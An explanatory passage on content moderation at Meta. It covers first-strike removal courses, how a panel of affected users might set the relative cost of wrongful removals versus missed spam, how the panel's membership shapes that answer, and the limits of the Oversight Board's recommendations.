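Meta also lets users who did break a rule erase a first strike for a minor violation by completing a short course. It removed over two million strikes this way in the first half of 2025. Nearly half of the users who answered a survey question said they hadn't known the rule. The course does consumers little harm if those users then follow the rule, but it doesn't help a publisher who followed the rule all along.

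### Asking the people affected

A panel can change who decides how much people's losses count, though it doesn't directly change the losses. Sekwenz reports research in which affected communities asked for more representation, clearer communication and ways to shape and challenge moderation decisions. A panel could set c by dividing 100 points between the harms of the two errors, much as the healthcare students did. If its members gave 80 points to a wrongful removal and 20 to a missed piece of spam, c would be 0.25 and the threshold 80%.

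A panel's answer would depend on its members. Suppose ten professional publishers would choose a c of 0.1 and 90 people who only read would choose 2. In a panel drawn at random from all users, the median answer would be 2. In a panel with equal numbers from each side, the answer would fall between 0.1 and 2, depending on how the members compromised. Neither panel would include people who are attacked in posts but don't use the platform. Choosing the members therefore already involves deciding how much weight to give each group's claims. On a neighbourhood forum, panels of people who both post and read would avoid some of this difficulty, because such people are harmed by both kinds of error over time. But there are few of them on a site where professionals make most of the videos.

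The company also has to follow the panel's answer. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up, can overrule the company on individual posts, but its wider recommendations are only advice. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them and had committed to implement 80% or at least explore whether it could. The Board has agreed to advise on extending user-written notes beyond the United States. It is also reviewing for the first time how Meta disables accounts, where a single false positive can do a publisher the most harm.
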